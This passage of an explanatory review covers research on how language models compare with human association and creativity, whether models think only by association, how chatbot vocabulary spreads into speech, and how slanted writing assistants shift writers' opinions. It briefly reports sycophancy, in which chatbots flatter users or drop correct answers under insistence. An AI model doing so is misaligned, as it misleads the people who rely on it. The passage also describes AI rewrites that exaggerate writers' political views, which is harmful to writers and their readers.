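| Ideas per participant or chat | 12.2 | 19.1 | 43.8 |
| Originality, all ideas | 1.97 | 2.11 | 1.99 |
| Originality, best three ideas | 2.00 | 2.59 | 2.25 |
| Average steps between two words | 3.43 | 3.33 | 4.38 |

The students' results fit the theory, since the more original half had slightly shorter paths. GPT-4o's results don't, because it had the longest paths but was still a little more original than the less original half of the students. Domanti and colleagues suggest that the model's speed or settings may have made up for its rigid network.

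There are simpler explanations. GPT-4o's lead over the less original students was only 0.02 across all ideas, and its best three ideas came from a much longer list. The networks are also hard to compare, because a network estimated from many students reflects differences between their minds, while GPT-4o's reflects how its lists varied from chat to chat. GPT-4o's network may therefore reveal little about how concepts connect inside the model.

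The most recent comparison is a study by Schapiro and colleagues, whose 2026 revision covers 35 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, and 75 people recruited online. One task was to connect two unrelated things through a chain of facts. Claude Opus 5, for example, got from radio to the Milky Way through the song "Vincent", a tribute to Vincent van Gogh, and his painting *The Starry Night*. Other tasks were to find analogies between unrelated things and to blend two things into a new concept based on something they share.

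| Valid responses | People | Models, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Association | 22.1% | 59.0% |
| Analogy | 32.9% | 53.4% |
| Blend | 12.8% | 43.4% |

On average, people scored lower across the tasks than every model. The scoring was done by three AI judges, and even when all three agreed, their judgements of analogies and blends matched human judgement only 75% of the time. Knowing many facts about famous people and places also helps on the association task, and the participants were not professional scientists or artists. But the gap is wide, and it would be wrong to cite older studies as evidence that chatbots are less original than the average person.

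Models that made more original associations also tended to do better on the other tasks, which supports Mednick's view. Other results suggest that people and models produce ideas in different ways. Analogy was easier than association for people but harder for models. People also relied more on everyday objects and feelings, such as rocks and happiness, while models relied more on names, such as Galileo and London.

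### Could a model think only by association?

In 2024, the philosophers Daniel Stoljar and Zhihe Vincent Zhang argued that ChatGPT doesn't think, because a thinker would be rational and ChatGPT is not. Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026), in *How LLMs Might Think*, reply that someone who reasons badly is still reasoning, and so still thinking. They then make a different claim: if language models think at all, they probably think only by association. They don't argue that models do think, and they accept that a network of connections could in principle do more than associate. Their argument has two premises:

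- If only extinction or counterconditioning can directly change a move from one thought to another, and reasons cannot, the move is probably associative.
- Only extinction or counterconditioning can directly change such moves in a language model.

Extinction is the fading of a learned association, as when a bell keeps ringing but no food arrives. Counterconditioning pairs something with the opposite value, such as a liked thing with something unpleasant. The first premise is plausible for people. Someone offered $50,000 to stop associating salt with pepper would have an excellent reason to stop, but would still associate them.

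To support the second premise, Gottlieb and colleagues go through the ways of changing a model. They count further pre-training as extinction. A model trained only on the sentence "colorless green ideas sleep furiously" will follow "sleep" with "furiously" until it has been trained on enough text in which other words follow "sleep". They count training on human ratings as counterconditioning, because low ratings for "that's a stupid question" attach a negative value to that response. They don't count changing the temperature as a direct change, because it affects every answer at once, rather like an electrode in the brain.

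The method of training doesn't settle what a model has learned. A child may learn long division through repeated practice and correction, and end up with a procedure that works on any numbers. The Stanford encyclopedia makes a similar point about a child whose father cooks as soon as he gets home. The child might link his father's arrival with dinner, or might learn the rule that if his father is home, dinner will come soon. If a model can learn rules this way, more training could change them. The argument therefore depends heavily on what happens when someone gives a model a reason in conversation.

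### Giving a chatbot a reason

Suppose a chatbot treats Baltimore as the capital of Texas, then corrects itself when a user points out that Baltimore isn't in Texas. Gottlieb and colleagues admit that this looks like responding to a reason, and that learning within a conversation doesn't look much like associative learning. But they argue that a thinker can respond to a reason only if the thinker believes it, and that a model's beliefs, if it has any, depend on its parameters, which stay fixed during a conversation. They conclude that the user's remark can't become one of the model's beliefs, or its reason for changing the answer.

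This argument may be right about standing beliefs, such as the belief that Paris is in France, which people have even when they are asleep. But it seems to overlook passing judgements, which Gottlieb and colleagues also count as thoughts and which people can reason from. Someone with severe amnesia can follow an argument and change their answer, then forget the exchange. They responded to a reason without storing a lasting belief. A model's temporary internal activity might play the same role as a passing judgement, even though the model's parameters are fixed.

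The speed of the change also weakens the argument, because extinction usually takes many trials, while one sentence can reverse a chatbot's answer. Given the pairs 1 and 3, 2 and 5, and 3 and 7, a model can also work out that 4 goes with 9, even though that pair hasn't appeared in the conversation. In Qiao's analysis, standard attention didn't follow the classical rule for learning associations, which is another reason for doubt.

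Still, a chatbot that changes its answer hasn't necessarily understood the reason. Chatbots are prone to sycophancy, the tendency to put agreeing with or flattering the user ahead of accuracy, and may abandon a correct answer because the user insists. A fair test would challenge a model's answers with a good reason, an equally confident bad reason, or insistence without a reason. If the good reason changed wrong answers far more often than the other two did, and the bad reason rarely changed correct ones, that would be strong evidence against the second premise. If all three worked equally well, the model would seem to be responding to pressure. The test should use invented facts so that the model can't recall the right answer.

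### Association and mathematical proof

The proofs that AI produced in autumn 2026 are further evidence against the idea that models think purely by association. In October, OpenAI released an AI-generated refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption about how long any program must take to solve a basic logic problem. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains that it came with a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Anthropic also produced a refutation, and reports in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) that a Claude model found the core algorithm without human input. Each step of such a proof has to follow from earlier ones, so a wrong step fails even if it sounds natural.

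Gottlieb and colleagues have a general reply to arguments from ability. Seeing requires inference, because the brain has to work out what is out there from ambiguous signals, but the visual system makes these inferences, not the person. Similarly, a model that writes proofs might generate steps by association while a checker rejects the bad ones. The system as a whole would then produce a valid proof even though the model never infers anything.

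But a checker can only reject steps, so the model still has to find good ones. A long proof has so many possible sequences of steps that a model choosing merely plausible ones would almost never reach the theorem. Something in the system has to track which steps are useful for this particular problem. If association can do that, we learn very little about a model's limits by calling it "purely associative".

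The philosopher Cameron Buckner would find this less surprising, because he rejects a sharp line between association and inference. As Gottlieb and colleagues describe his view, inference is a refined form of association, and in its simplest form it is a judgement that the present case is similar to earlier ones. His example is a group of lions in the Selous Game Reserve. Lions don't usually hunt giraffes, which can kick them, but these lions have learned that a giraffe stuck in a sandy riverbed is safe to attack.

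On this view, a model could reach a proof by highly refined association, and that process could also count as inference. But Buckner's account explains how lions think better than it explains formal logic, because whether a step in a proof is valid depends on its form, not on its similarity to earlier steps. Similarity may well explain how a mathematician, or a model, chooses which step to try next. The proofs are therefore compatible with a great deal of association in AI, but they make it hard to believe that models lack whatever reasoning requires.

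### From resemblance to influence

A model can influence people even if it doesn't produce ideas the way they do, because its text acts on a reader through the reader's own memory. If Ana reads "use the boot as a flowerpot", the words activate FLOWERPOT in her memory whether they came from a model that searches memory as she does, a gardening book or a program that picks objects at random.

Resemblance isn't enough for influence either. A perfect copy of Ana's semantic memory would have no effect on her if she never read its output, and little effect on her ideas if it only suggested what she was about to think of anyway.

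Resemblance could still make suggestions easier to absorb. If a suggestion is close to what Ana already has in mind, she should understand it quickly and connect it to other things she knows. But if people learn from prediction error, a suggestion she fully expects will barely change her associations. The suggestions with the most lasting effect may be those she can easily follow but would not have reached herself. This is a reasonable guess based on theories of memory, but it has not been established for chatbots.

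The most relevant evidence is a 2026 study by Eric Lacosse and colleagues. According to Leckie and colleagues, it found that language models can help people retrieve more items when they work together on tasks such as naming animals. This is a real effect of AI on human memory, but resemblance between the models and human memory may not be the cause. Seeing the word "river" makes "crocodile" easier to retrieve, so a printed list of habitats might help too.

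To find out whether resemblance matters, researchers would need to compare equally relevant hints from models that search memory in more and less human ways. They could create such models with Leckie and colleagues' method of changing how often a model switches category. A second test a week later, without hints, could show whether people had absorbed anything. Until someone runs such an experiment, the differences between people and models are at least as good a reason to expect influence as the similarities, because a model that produces Galileo where most people think of a rock can add to their ideas.

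## How chatbot vocabulary enters human speech

Vocabulary is the easiest part of AI influence to measure, because researchers can count words. Early versions of ChatGPT used words such as "delve", "meticulous", "boast" and "underscore" far more often than people did. Several of these words soon became more common in academic writing. There is now good evidence that some also entered unscripted speech, at least for a time and mainly among people who talk about science and technology. There is much less evidence that this changed how anyone thinks.

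### Why speech is a better test than writing

Someone who finds "delve" in a 2024 essay can't tell whether the author chose the word or pasted it from ChatGPT. Pasting is common enough to badly distort word counts. In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran English-language web pages through an AI detector and found signs of AI authorship in over a third of those published since ChatGPT's release. On pages from that period, words typical of AI rose from 12 per 10,000 words in early 2023 to 26 in early 2026. Much of this rise probably comes from AI-generated text, so it reveals little about the vocabulary of the people who posted it. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) reports a rise in news writing in other languages too, but the same doubt applies.

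Unscripted speech largely avoids this problem. A podcast guest who says "delve" mid-sentence has no time to consult a chatbot, so the word must come from memory. The guest may still have picked it up from a colleague's email rather than a chatbot. Lectures are weaker evidence than conversation because a lecturer may be reading a script that ChatGPT drafted.

### Finding the words and the conversations

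The largest study of speech is by Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, who substantially revised it in July 2026. They first had to establish which words ChatGPT prefers. They took scientific abstracts that people had written, asked three early GPT models to polish, improve or clarify each one, and counted how many abstracts contained a given word before and after. If p is the share of abstracts containing the word, its score is

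score = ln[p(AI) / (1 − p(AI))] − ln[p(human) / (1 − p(human))]

A word that went from 1 in 1,000 abstracts to 50 in 1,000 would score about 4. "Delve" scored more than 4, the highest of any word. Nobody knows which models and instructions people used, so the researchers repeated the calculation with 1,000 random mixtures of them and took the median.

Models probably acquired these preferences from training on human ratings. *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024) suggests that hurried raters may have judged answers by particular words instead of content. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites a later study, of a Llama model, that ties the overuse more directly to this training.

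Yakura and colleagues then collected 1.4 million English-language podcast episodes from 2017 to April 2026. They kept an episode only if its middle ten minutes contained at least two speakers and four exchanges between them. Co-hosts can read from a script too, so three people rated 399 episodes for spontaneity, listening for filler words, hesitations and corrections. The researchers used these ratings to train a classifier, which was about 90% accurate on episodes they had held back. Filtering with the classifier left 824,634 episodes, or 737,083 hours of talk. They also used a language model to exclude irrelevant uses of the words they counted, such as "Swift" in "Taylor Swift".

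### A stand-in for a world without ChatGPT

To separate ChatGPT's effect from existing trends, Yakura and colleagues built a synthetic control for each word, using a weighted mix of other words to estimate what would have happened without ChatGPT. This estimates the missing Y₀ for a population of speakers instead of one person.

For "delve", they looked for words whose use had followed a similar path over the six years before the release. They excluded the 20 words closest in meaning, because people who start saying "delve" may say "explore" less. They also excluded words that ChatGPT clearly favoured or avoided. From the 100 best matches, a program then chose weights that added up to 1 and reproduced the earlier path of "delve" as closely as possible:

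synthetic "delve" = 0.24 "arc" + 0.20 "dose" + 0.16 "convey" + 0.12 "trauma" + 0.11 "Mars" + smaller terms

The mix looks absurd because the method uses only how often people had said these words, not their meanings. If the mix predicts that 10 episodes in 1,000 will contain "delve" and 14.4 do, the estimated effect is +44%.

The researchers tested how easily chance could produce such a gap by repeating the procedure for each of the 100 other words, as if ChatGPT favoured that word. None departed from its control as sharply as "delve" did, relative to how well each control had fitted before the release. The main weakness is the assumption that ChatGPT did not change how often people said the words that make up the control. If it also made people say "convey" more often, the estimate for "delve" is too low.

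### The rise and fall of "delve"

These are the estimated effects on the share of episodes containing "delve", with 95% confidence intervals:

| Podcasts | 13–18 months after release | November 2025 to April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% (+22 to +63) | −15% (−35 to +8) |
| Education | +32% (−5 to +75) | −11% (−40 to +31) |
| Business | +31% (0 to +67) | −30% (−50 to +3) |
| Sports | −7% (−40 to +41) | −38% (−68 to +13) |
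| General sample | +9% (−15 to +32) | −35% (−57 to −7) |

The rise in "delve" is convincing in science and technology and barely reaches statistical significance in business. In the general sample, the rise could easily be zero. For "delve", Yakura and colleagues therefore have good evidence only for people in fields where early exposure to ChatGPT was probably high, although they write of an effect on speech "at a population scale".

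Of the 36 words with the highest scores, 28 became more common in science and technology podcasts relative to their earlier trends, 13 of them clearly. Only two clearly became less common. On average, the growth of these 36 words sped up by about 7% a year. The researchers tried 28 false release dates, all too early for ChatGPT to have had an effect, and found no similar acceleration. Use of "delve" has since fallen, but use of "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" remains elevated.

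However, people kept using the words that ChatGPT avoids. This makes sense if they learn from what they read, because a word's absence is much harder to notice than its presence.

### What a short conversation can do

To test the effect of direct contact with a chatbot, Yakura and colleagues ran a preregistered experiment (they published their plan before collecting the data) with 496 people recruited online. Each participant played a guessing game with a chatbot, using its typed answers to work out which of six pictures it had been shown. The researchers had secretly instructed the chatbot to use only one word from each of nine pairs, such as "mug" instead of "cup" or "repair" instead of "fix". They chose at random which word from each pair a participant would see. After each of the 12 rounds, the participant described the correct picture aloud.

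During the game, participants used the chatbot's word 61% of the time and the other word 17% of the time. After three minutes of arithmetic and visual puzzles, they described new pictures with no chatbot present, and used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the other word 23% of the time. Finally, they chose which word in each pair they would prefer to use, and picked the chatbot's word 63% of the time. Only 15 of the 496 participants had noticed anything about the chatbot's vocabulary.

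Because participants were randomly assigned, the chatbot almost certainly caused this. Yakura and colleagues interpret the effect as entrenchment, in which repeated exposure makes a word part of a person's active vocabulary. That may be right, but three minutes is a short time. Participants had also said many of the words aloud during the game, which could have strengthened their memory as much as reading them did. They described the new pictures for an imagined future player of the same game, so they had some reason to stick with words that had worked. The effect was smaller in the final choice, which comes closer to measuring a person's own preference. A surprise test in an unrelated conversation a month later would give much better evidence of entrenchment.

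People adapt to one another's words, and they may adapt to a chatbot's in much the same way. *Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (2026) compares conversations in eight languages and finds that people adjust to language models at about the same rate as to other people.

Yakura and colleagues simulated 2,000 speakers who copied words from their neighbours, then added one source that always used the same word and spoke to at most 10% of them. The word also spread among speakers who had no direct contact with the source. This shows that indirect spread is possible, but a simulation can't show how much of it happened on podcasts.

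### A smaller study with a weaker pattern

For *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025) gathered 22.1 million words from 17 conversational podcasts on science and technology, with equal numbers of episodes from before and after 2022. Of 34 words that earlier research had linked to AI, 20 occurred in the recordings. Fourteen of these became more common, five significantly: "surpass", "boast", "strategically", "significant" and "align". "Align" may have risen because people were talking more about aligning AI with human values. "Realm" and "crucial" became significantly less common. Overall, use of the 20 words rose by about 23%, while use of their synonyms hardly changed.

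"Delve" rose by 47%, very close to Yakura and colleagues' estimate, but the change was not statistically significant. Judging by the frequencies, speakers said it only about 30 times in the earlier recordings and 50 times in the later ones. At 150 words a minute, that is once every 38 hours of talk before 2022 and once every 26 hours afterwards, a change few listeners would notice.

The two studies disagree on some other words. "Crucial" shows one of the clearest rises in Yakura and colleagues' data, but it fell by 25% in Anderson and colleagues' recordings. This may be partly because Yakura and colleagues measure change against a predicted path, so a word already in decline can count as rising if its decline slows. The mix of speakers also matters. Lex Fridman's podcast alone supplied about 21% of the earlier words and 31% of the later ones, so his speech habits and those of his guests could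 have shifted the totals.

Anderson and colleagues reasonably decline to say that AI caused the changes, because they have no counterfactual. Many of the words were already becoming more common in writing before ChatGPT, and they may simply have come into fashion, as "dude" and "touch base" did in the 2000s. Yakura and colleagues used a synthetic control and tested false release dates, which makes coincidence a much less likely explanation for their results, though a fashion that happened to take off in late 2022 would look the same.

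### Why "delve" fell back

In podcasts, the effect on "delve" peaked around mid-2024. By then, researchers and journalists had made the word notorious as a sign of AI, and in May OpenAI had replaced GPT-3.5 with GPT-4o in the free version of ChatGPT. Either could explain the decline after the peak, but the podcast data alone can't distinguish between them.

In *Human-LLM Coevolution*, Geng and Trotta (2025) found that "delve" and similar words began to decline in academic abstracts in April 2024, just after researchers had publicly linked them to AI and before GPT-4o came out. "Significant", which fewer people associated with AI, kept rising. Public awareness explains this pattern better than a new model does. But authors can remove a word from a paper without changing how they talk. They can edit the chatbot's draft or tell the chatbot which words to avoid, an instruction that Geng and Trotta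 found works fairly well.

Newer models also use "delve" less. When GPT-3.5 edited abstracts, it multiplied the odds that one would contain the word by about 380. The multiplier was 100 for GPT-4-turbo, 40 for GPT-4o and 0.7 for GPT-5, which uses the word slightly less than people do. GPT-4o can therefore explain a slower rise in mid-2024, although its users still saw a lot of "delve". GPT-5 would have removed most of the remaining exposure when it arrived in 2025.

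Less exposure to a word should only return it to its old level. If "delve" really fell below that level, some speakers were probably avoiding it because they didn't want to sound like a chatbot. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because the only clear fall below the baseline is in the general sample, which had shown no clear rise. By then the synthetic control was also predicting more than three years ahead, and news about space or public health could easily have changed how often people said comparison words such as "Mars" or "dose".

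Chatbot vocabulary has followed different paths in speech and writing. Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues (2026), in *How Did Writing Change At CHI?*, counted words in the papers of a large conference on human-computer interaction. "Delve" rose from 0.07 uses per 10,000 words in 2022 to 0.64 in 2024, then fell to 0.06 in 2026. "Showcase" also fell again in the papers but has stayed elevated in podcasts. "Underscore" rose tenfold in the papers from 2022 to 2026, while its use in podcasts declined after ChatGPT's release. Authors may be accepting "underscore" from a chatbot without adopting it into their own vocabulary.

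The words that have stayed common in speech are more interesting than "delve". GPT-5 no longer overuses most of the words that earlier versions of ChatGPT did, so if "boast" and "meticulous" remain common for several more years, people are probably learning them from one another.

### A new word for the same thought

Hiromu Yakura told Communications of the ACM that a shift in language can "reshape thinking, culture, and public discourse". That may be true, but neither the podcasts nor the experiment tested it. The researchers chose pairs of familiar words for the same thing, so a participant who switched from "cup" to "mug" had no new idea about cups. Similarly, someone who starts saying "delve into" instead of "look into" may still be doing the same thing.

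A word is more likely to affect thought if it introduces a distinction or a judgement. A manager who starts calling every problem "crucial" might come to treat minor problems as urgent. Or the manager might just be using a stronger word for the same opinion, just as people usually say "awesome" without feeling awe. To test whether learning words can teach people a distinction, researchers could have a chatbot teach one group two words for two kinds of crack in a vase, and teach another group the same words as synonyms. Both groups would then sort new pictures without speaking. If the first group sorted them differently from the second, it would have learned a new concept as well as new words.

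Anderson and colleagues worry that political and social beliefs could "seep in" through repeated exposure as words do. The experiment shows that a chatbot can change people's habits without their noticing. But how easily words change is a poor guide to how easily beliefs do, because hardly anyone has a reason to insist on "cup" over "mug", while people often have reasons, friends and past decisions supporting their opinions.

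## How writing suggestions change ideas and opinions

When someone writes out an opinion, an AI assistant that suggests the next sentence can affect what they say as well as how they phrase it. In experiments, slanted suggestions changed the points people made and, at least for a few minutes, the opinions they reported. Ordinary assistants also change the content of people's writing, but it is much less clear whether they change the writers' opinions.

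### How suggestions interrupt writing

The standard psychological model of writing, which Linda Flower and John Hayes set out in 1981, begins with the writer's memory. The topic and intended readers prompt the writer to recall experiences, facts and opinions. The writer forms an idea from some of this material, puts it into words, writes them down and evaluates the result. Writers move back and forth between these steps, but the ideas they evaluate are mostly ones they found themselves.

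When a writer stops typing, an inline assistant suggests a continuation at the cursor, which the writer can accept by pressing a key. Email programs and word processors offer this feature to save typing. But people often stop typing to think, so they may see a suggested idea before they have formed their own.

Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, interviewed 19 people who had just used an AI assistant to write a short post about the impact of social media on society. The assistant ran on a version of GPT-3 that the researchers had secretly instructed to favour one side, and it suggested text after a pause of about two seconds. During each interview, the researchers replayed the writing session and stopped at each suggestion to ask what the person had been thinking. They concluded that many participants had switched to reactive writing, in which a person mainly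 evaluates and extends AI suggestions instead of first generating ideas.

Reactive writing starts when a suggestion draws the writer's attention away from a half-formed thought. As one participant put it, "I'm not in my head thinking. I'm reading." The writer then decides whether to keep the text, mainly by asking whether they agree with it, which Bhat and colleagues call agreement-governed inclusion. This test is easy to pass because people agree with many statements they would never have thought of making. Some participants also accepted sentences because they admired the prose or because accepting them was easier than writing their own.

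In the last step, post-hoc personalization, the writer shortens the accepted sentence, swaps in more familiar words or adds an example from their own life, but usually keeps the central idea. Personal experience is the source of ideas in the standard model, but in reactive writing it often supports an idea that the assistant supplied.

### One writer's paragraph

P7, a participant in a study by Bhat and colleagues, planned to write that social media helps people with particular interests, such as hobbies or "broad philosophical debates", find one another. As P7 began to type, the assistant offered similar but more general sentences about social media being good for society and connecting people all over the world.

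P7 found these sentences a little generic and would not have written them, but accepted them because they didn't contradict the planned argument. One suggestion began "overall, social media is good for society". P7 deleted "overall" because they were unsure whether the benefits outweighed the harms, but the remaining claim that social media is good for society was hardly more cautious. P7 then felt a need to explain how social media connects people and why the claim was true, and did so from personal experience.

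When the researchers asked whether the assistant had influenced the post, P7 said no, "because in the end I chose not to use some of its suggestions". But rejecting some suggestions doesn't stop the accepted ones from having an effect. P7 would probably have written a favourable post anyway, but its structure seems to have changed. P7 came to the task with only a thought about hobbies, which became support for a claim about society as a whole.

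The assistant influenced some other participants more. P15 planned to focus on the benefits of social media but accepted critical suggestions about fake news, mental health and harassment because "they weren't wrong". P1 read the suggestions in full for about four sentences, then began to trust the assistant and accept text without reading to the end. P5 disliked the assistant's positive tone and wrote negative points to rebut it, but still let the assistant set the subject. P6, a trained writer, typed fast to keep suggestions from appearing.

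### Do suggested topics reach writers' own words?

Nineteen interviews can't show how common any of this is, and people may misremember their reasons even when shown a replay. Bhat and colleagues therefore also analysed 1,291 writing sessions from an earlier experiment, reported in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023). People wrote about social media with a slanted AI assistant in 829 sessions and without AI in the other 462.

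People with the assistant took about 31% of their text from its suggestions but finished only about 7.5% sooner, in roughly 250 seconds instead of 269. Suggestions were on their screens for about 110 seconds. Bhat and colleagues simulated when suggestions would have appeared to the people without AI, and estimated that ordinary pauses could account for 72 of those seconds. The participants with the assistant probably spent much of the remaining time reading and judging suggestions, which fits what the interviewees described.

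The researchers then used a language model to sort the suggestions and the essays into 20 topics, such as addiction, bullying and global connections. If a person had seen at least one suggestion on a topic, the odds that the topic appeared in their essay were about four times as high. When the researchers counted only the text people had written themselves, the odds were still 1.65 times as high. For each suggestion they saw on a topic, people wrote about two more words of their own on it.

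These figures somewhat overstate the assistant's effect, because the suggestions continued whatever the person had typed. Someone who had just written that teenagers can't put their phones down would tend to get a suggestion about addiction, and might have written more about addiction anyway. The comparison between groups is better evidence, since Jakesch and colleagues assigned the assistants at random. People with the critical assistant devoted more of their essays to addiction, bullying and loneliness than people without AI did, and people with the positive assistant devoted more to global connections. The assistants almost certainly changed what the finished essays were about. They probably also changed what people wrote in their own words, but this is less certain.

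### From the page to the writer's opinion

People can submit sentences they don't believe, so Jakesch and colleagues tested whether a slanted writing assistant affects opinions as well as text. They recruited 1,506 Americans to answer the question "Is social media good for society?" in a mock online discussion, and gave two-thirds of them an assistant that favoured one side. They inserted a hidden instruction just before the writer's latest sentence, because the model otherwise tended to follow the writer's own view. Independent raters judged that 86% of the assistant's full-sentence suggestions supported the intended side.

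People with the positive assistant were about twice as likely as people without AI to argue that social media is good, and the critical assistant had an equally large effect in the other direction. People wrote 63% of their sentences entirely by themselves, and even those who spent four to six minutes on the post clearly tended to take their assistant's side, so the effect did not come only from people accepting suggestions to finish quickly.

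In a survey afterwards, 45% of people who had used the positive assistant said that social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written without an assistant. The two assistants moved the average answer by 0.22 and 0.19 standard deviations, which psychologists would call small effects. They are still notable because people used the tool for only a few minutes and most regarded it as help with typing.

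Jakesch and colleagues waited until the end to ask participants what they had thought before the discussion, because stating a view at the start might have made people stick to it. The assistants had affected these answers too, by 0.14 standard deviations. Some people apparently misremembered their earlier opinion, or answered both questions based on whatever was on their mind.

Much of the same team, led by Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University, published two further experiments in *Science Advances* in March 2026, with 2,582 participants in total. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes them in detail. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardized tests in education, some with suggestions that favoured the tests. Afterwards, the opinions of those who had received these suggestions were nearly half a point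 closer to the assistant's side, on a five-point scale, than those of people who had written alone. The average would move about that far if half of them moved one step, for example from "not sure" to a mild yes.

The second experiment had a baseline, which the 2023 study lacked. It recorded the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* gives an example in which a participant typed "In my view" and the assistant continued that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment. People who received such suggestions moved from their earlier opinions towards the assistant's side, while people who wrote alone did not. This makes it very hard to attribute the result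 to differences that already existed between the groups.

### Why would writing change a mind?

The simplest explanation is that people learned something from the suggestions. A person who has never thought about the constitutional argument against the death penalty may reasonably find it convincing. To test this, Williams-Ceci and colleagues showed another group in the first experiment a list of the AI's arguments before they wrote. According to Dolan, the list had a weaker effect than the suggestions. Information is therefore probably not the whole explanation, but the comparison isn't quite fair, because the suggestions appeared while people were writing and continued their own sentences, so people may have paid more attention to them. A stricter test would show some writers the same suggestions at the same moments without letting them insert any.

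Another possibility is self-persuasion, in which people are swayed by arguments they have produced or developed themselves. In one of the two main accounts, cognitive dissonance theory, people feel uncomfortable when their words conflict with their beliefs, and may adjust the belief. In the other, self-perception theory, people without a firm opinion work out what they think partly from what they have said. P7's explanation of why social media is good is the kind of elaboration that should strengthen self-persuasion.

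A third account is selective retrieval, which psychologists also call biased scanning. When someone writes in favour of one side, the reasons and memories that support it become easier to recall, so they come to mind first if a survey follows a few minutes later. This fits well with spreading activation, since a suggestion that mentions bullying should make a reader's own memories of bullying easier to recall even if the reader rejects the suggestion.

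In the first experiment, about 30% of the people who received suggestions accepted none of them, yet their opinions still shifted. Selective retrieval explains this more easily than either kind of self-persuasion, because these people had not used the assistant's words as their own. Self-persuasion is still possible, since they may have written about the suggested points in their own words. One of Bhat and colleagues' interviewees remembered a rejected suggestion and wanted to "put my spin on" it.

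Researchers could distinguish between these accounts by asking half the writers to list the best arguments on both sides before they take the survey. If the shift came from selective retrieval, the list should shrink it considerably. If people inferred their opinion from their own post, the list should matter less because they would still have the post to infer from. Researchers could also separately analyze people like P5, who argue against the suggestions. Self-persuasion should push them away from the assistant's side, and an average over everyone would hide this.

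### Why warnings failed

Most people didn't notice the slant. In the 2023 experiment, only 10% of people who agreed with the assistant's slant and 30% of those who disagreed with it said the suggestions were not balanced and reasonable. In the newer experiments, about three-quarters of the people who received suggestions called them reasonable and balanced, and most denied that the assistant had influenced their thinking.

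Williams-Ceci and colleagues expected a warning to help, as it sometimes does with misinformation. In their second experiment, they told some people about the bias before they started writing and others straight afterwards. Neither group's opinions shifted less than those of people who got no warning.

P15's remark that the suggestions "weren't wrong" points to a likely reason. People who are warned about misinformation can look up a claim and find out that it's false. But a slanted assistant's suggestions may all be true, with the bias lying in which ones it offers. For example, a parent who writes to a school about a phone ban might see six sound arguments for the ban and none against it. Even if the parent knows that the assistant favours bans, they still have to find the missing arguments themselves, which takes the effort that the assistant was supposed to save.

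Naaman told Science News that he writes down his own thoughts before he asks an AI for help, so he knows the original idea is his. This makes sense if the main problem is that AI suggestions interrupt people's thinking. Bhat and colleagues recommend that designers show inline suggestions only when the writer's direction is already clear, and put suggestions that could change the argument somewhere less prominent, such as a sidebar. However, writing first doesn't ensure that the final text will express what the writer thought.

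### Letting a chatbot write the whole paragraph

Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, had 1,501 adults in the United Kingdom do what Naaman recommends. For each of three political proposals, participants first rated their agreement, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote its own version from the rating, the reasons or the paragraph. The models had no instructions to favour a side. The researchers asked participants to edit the AI's paragraph until it reflected their opinion.

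People edited only 23% of the AI paragraphs, and most of the edits were minor. They preferred the AI's version to their own 63% of the time. In just over half of those cases, they said that it reflected their opinion better than their own paragraph did. A low rate of editing isn't proof of carelessness, because a paragraph that already says what someone thinks needs no changes. But about 10,000 other people rated the paragraphs without knowing who or what had written them, and got a different impression of the writers from the AI's versions:

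| How the text or writer seemed | Change with AI, on a 100-point scale | How acceptable writers found such a change, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| More informative | +23.4 | 72.5 |
| Clearer | +9.5 | 80.8 |
| More relevant | +8.7 | 71.7 |
| More extreme in political opinion | +4.5 | 35.0 |

The writers also seemed 7.8 points more confident. In a follow-up with 669 new writers, some saw a pop-up notice that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme. They edited no more than the others and preferred the AI's version just as often.

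Röttger and colleagues then tried to fix the problem in the model. Telling it to preserve the writer's position reduced the exaggeration from 7.4 points to 6.2, which could easily be chance. Having the model write several versions and choosing the one with the least predicted distortion reduced the exaggeration to 3.4 points. But writers then preferred the AI's paragraph only 49% of the time, down from 59%, partly because the chosen versions seemed less clear and confident. A company that wants people to like its assistant therefore has little reason to use this method.

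The study measured how writers came across, not whether their opinions changed. However, a further experiment in the study found an indirect effect on readers' opinions. On a 100-point scale, nearly 8,000 readers moved 1.4 points further towards the position of an AI-assisted paragraph than towards that of an unassisted one.

### Essays that became neutral and edits that changed meaning

The essays shifted in another direction in the experiment by Abdulhai and colleagues, where participants wrote about whether money leads to happiness. People who had a chatbot generate much of the text were more likely to take no side. The researchers describe this as an increase of nearly 70%, which is relative to the share of neutral essays among people without AI. If that share had been 20%, for example, the share among heavy users would be about 34%.

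These heavy users chose to rely on the chatbot, so they may have had no strong view to begin with. The lighter users wrote essays much like those of people without AI, which could mean that light use is harmless or that people with something to say do more of the work themselves. Heavy users reported that their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied with the result as everyone else.

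AI made writers more neutral in one study and more extreme in the other, probably because of whether users gave the chatbot a position. Röttger and colleagues' participants always did, and the models expressed it more firmly. Someone who asks for an essay about money and happiness may not give a position, so the chatbot would naturally default to a balanced answer. If so, a chatbot will tend to strengthen an opinion that the user states and leave out one that the user holds but doesn't mention.

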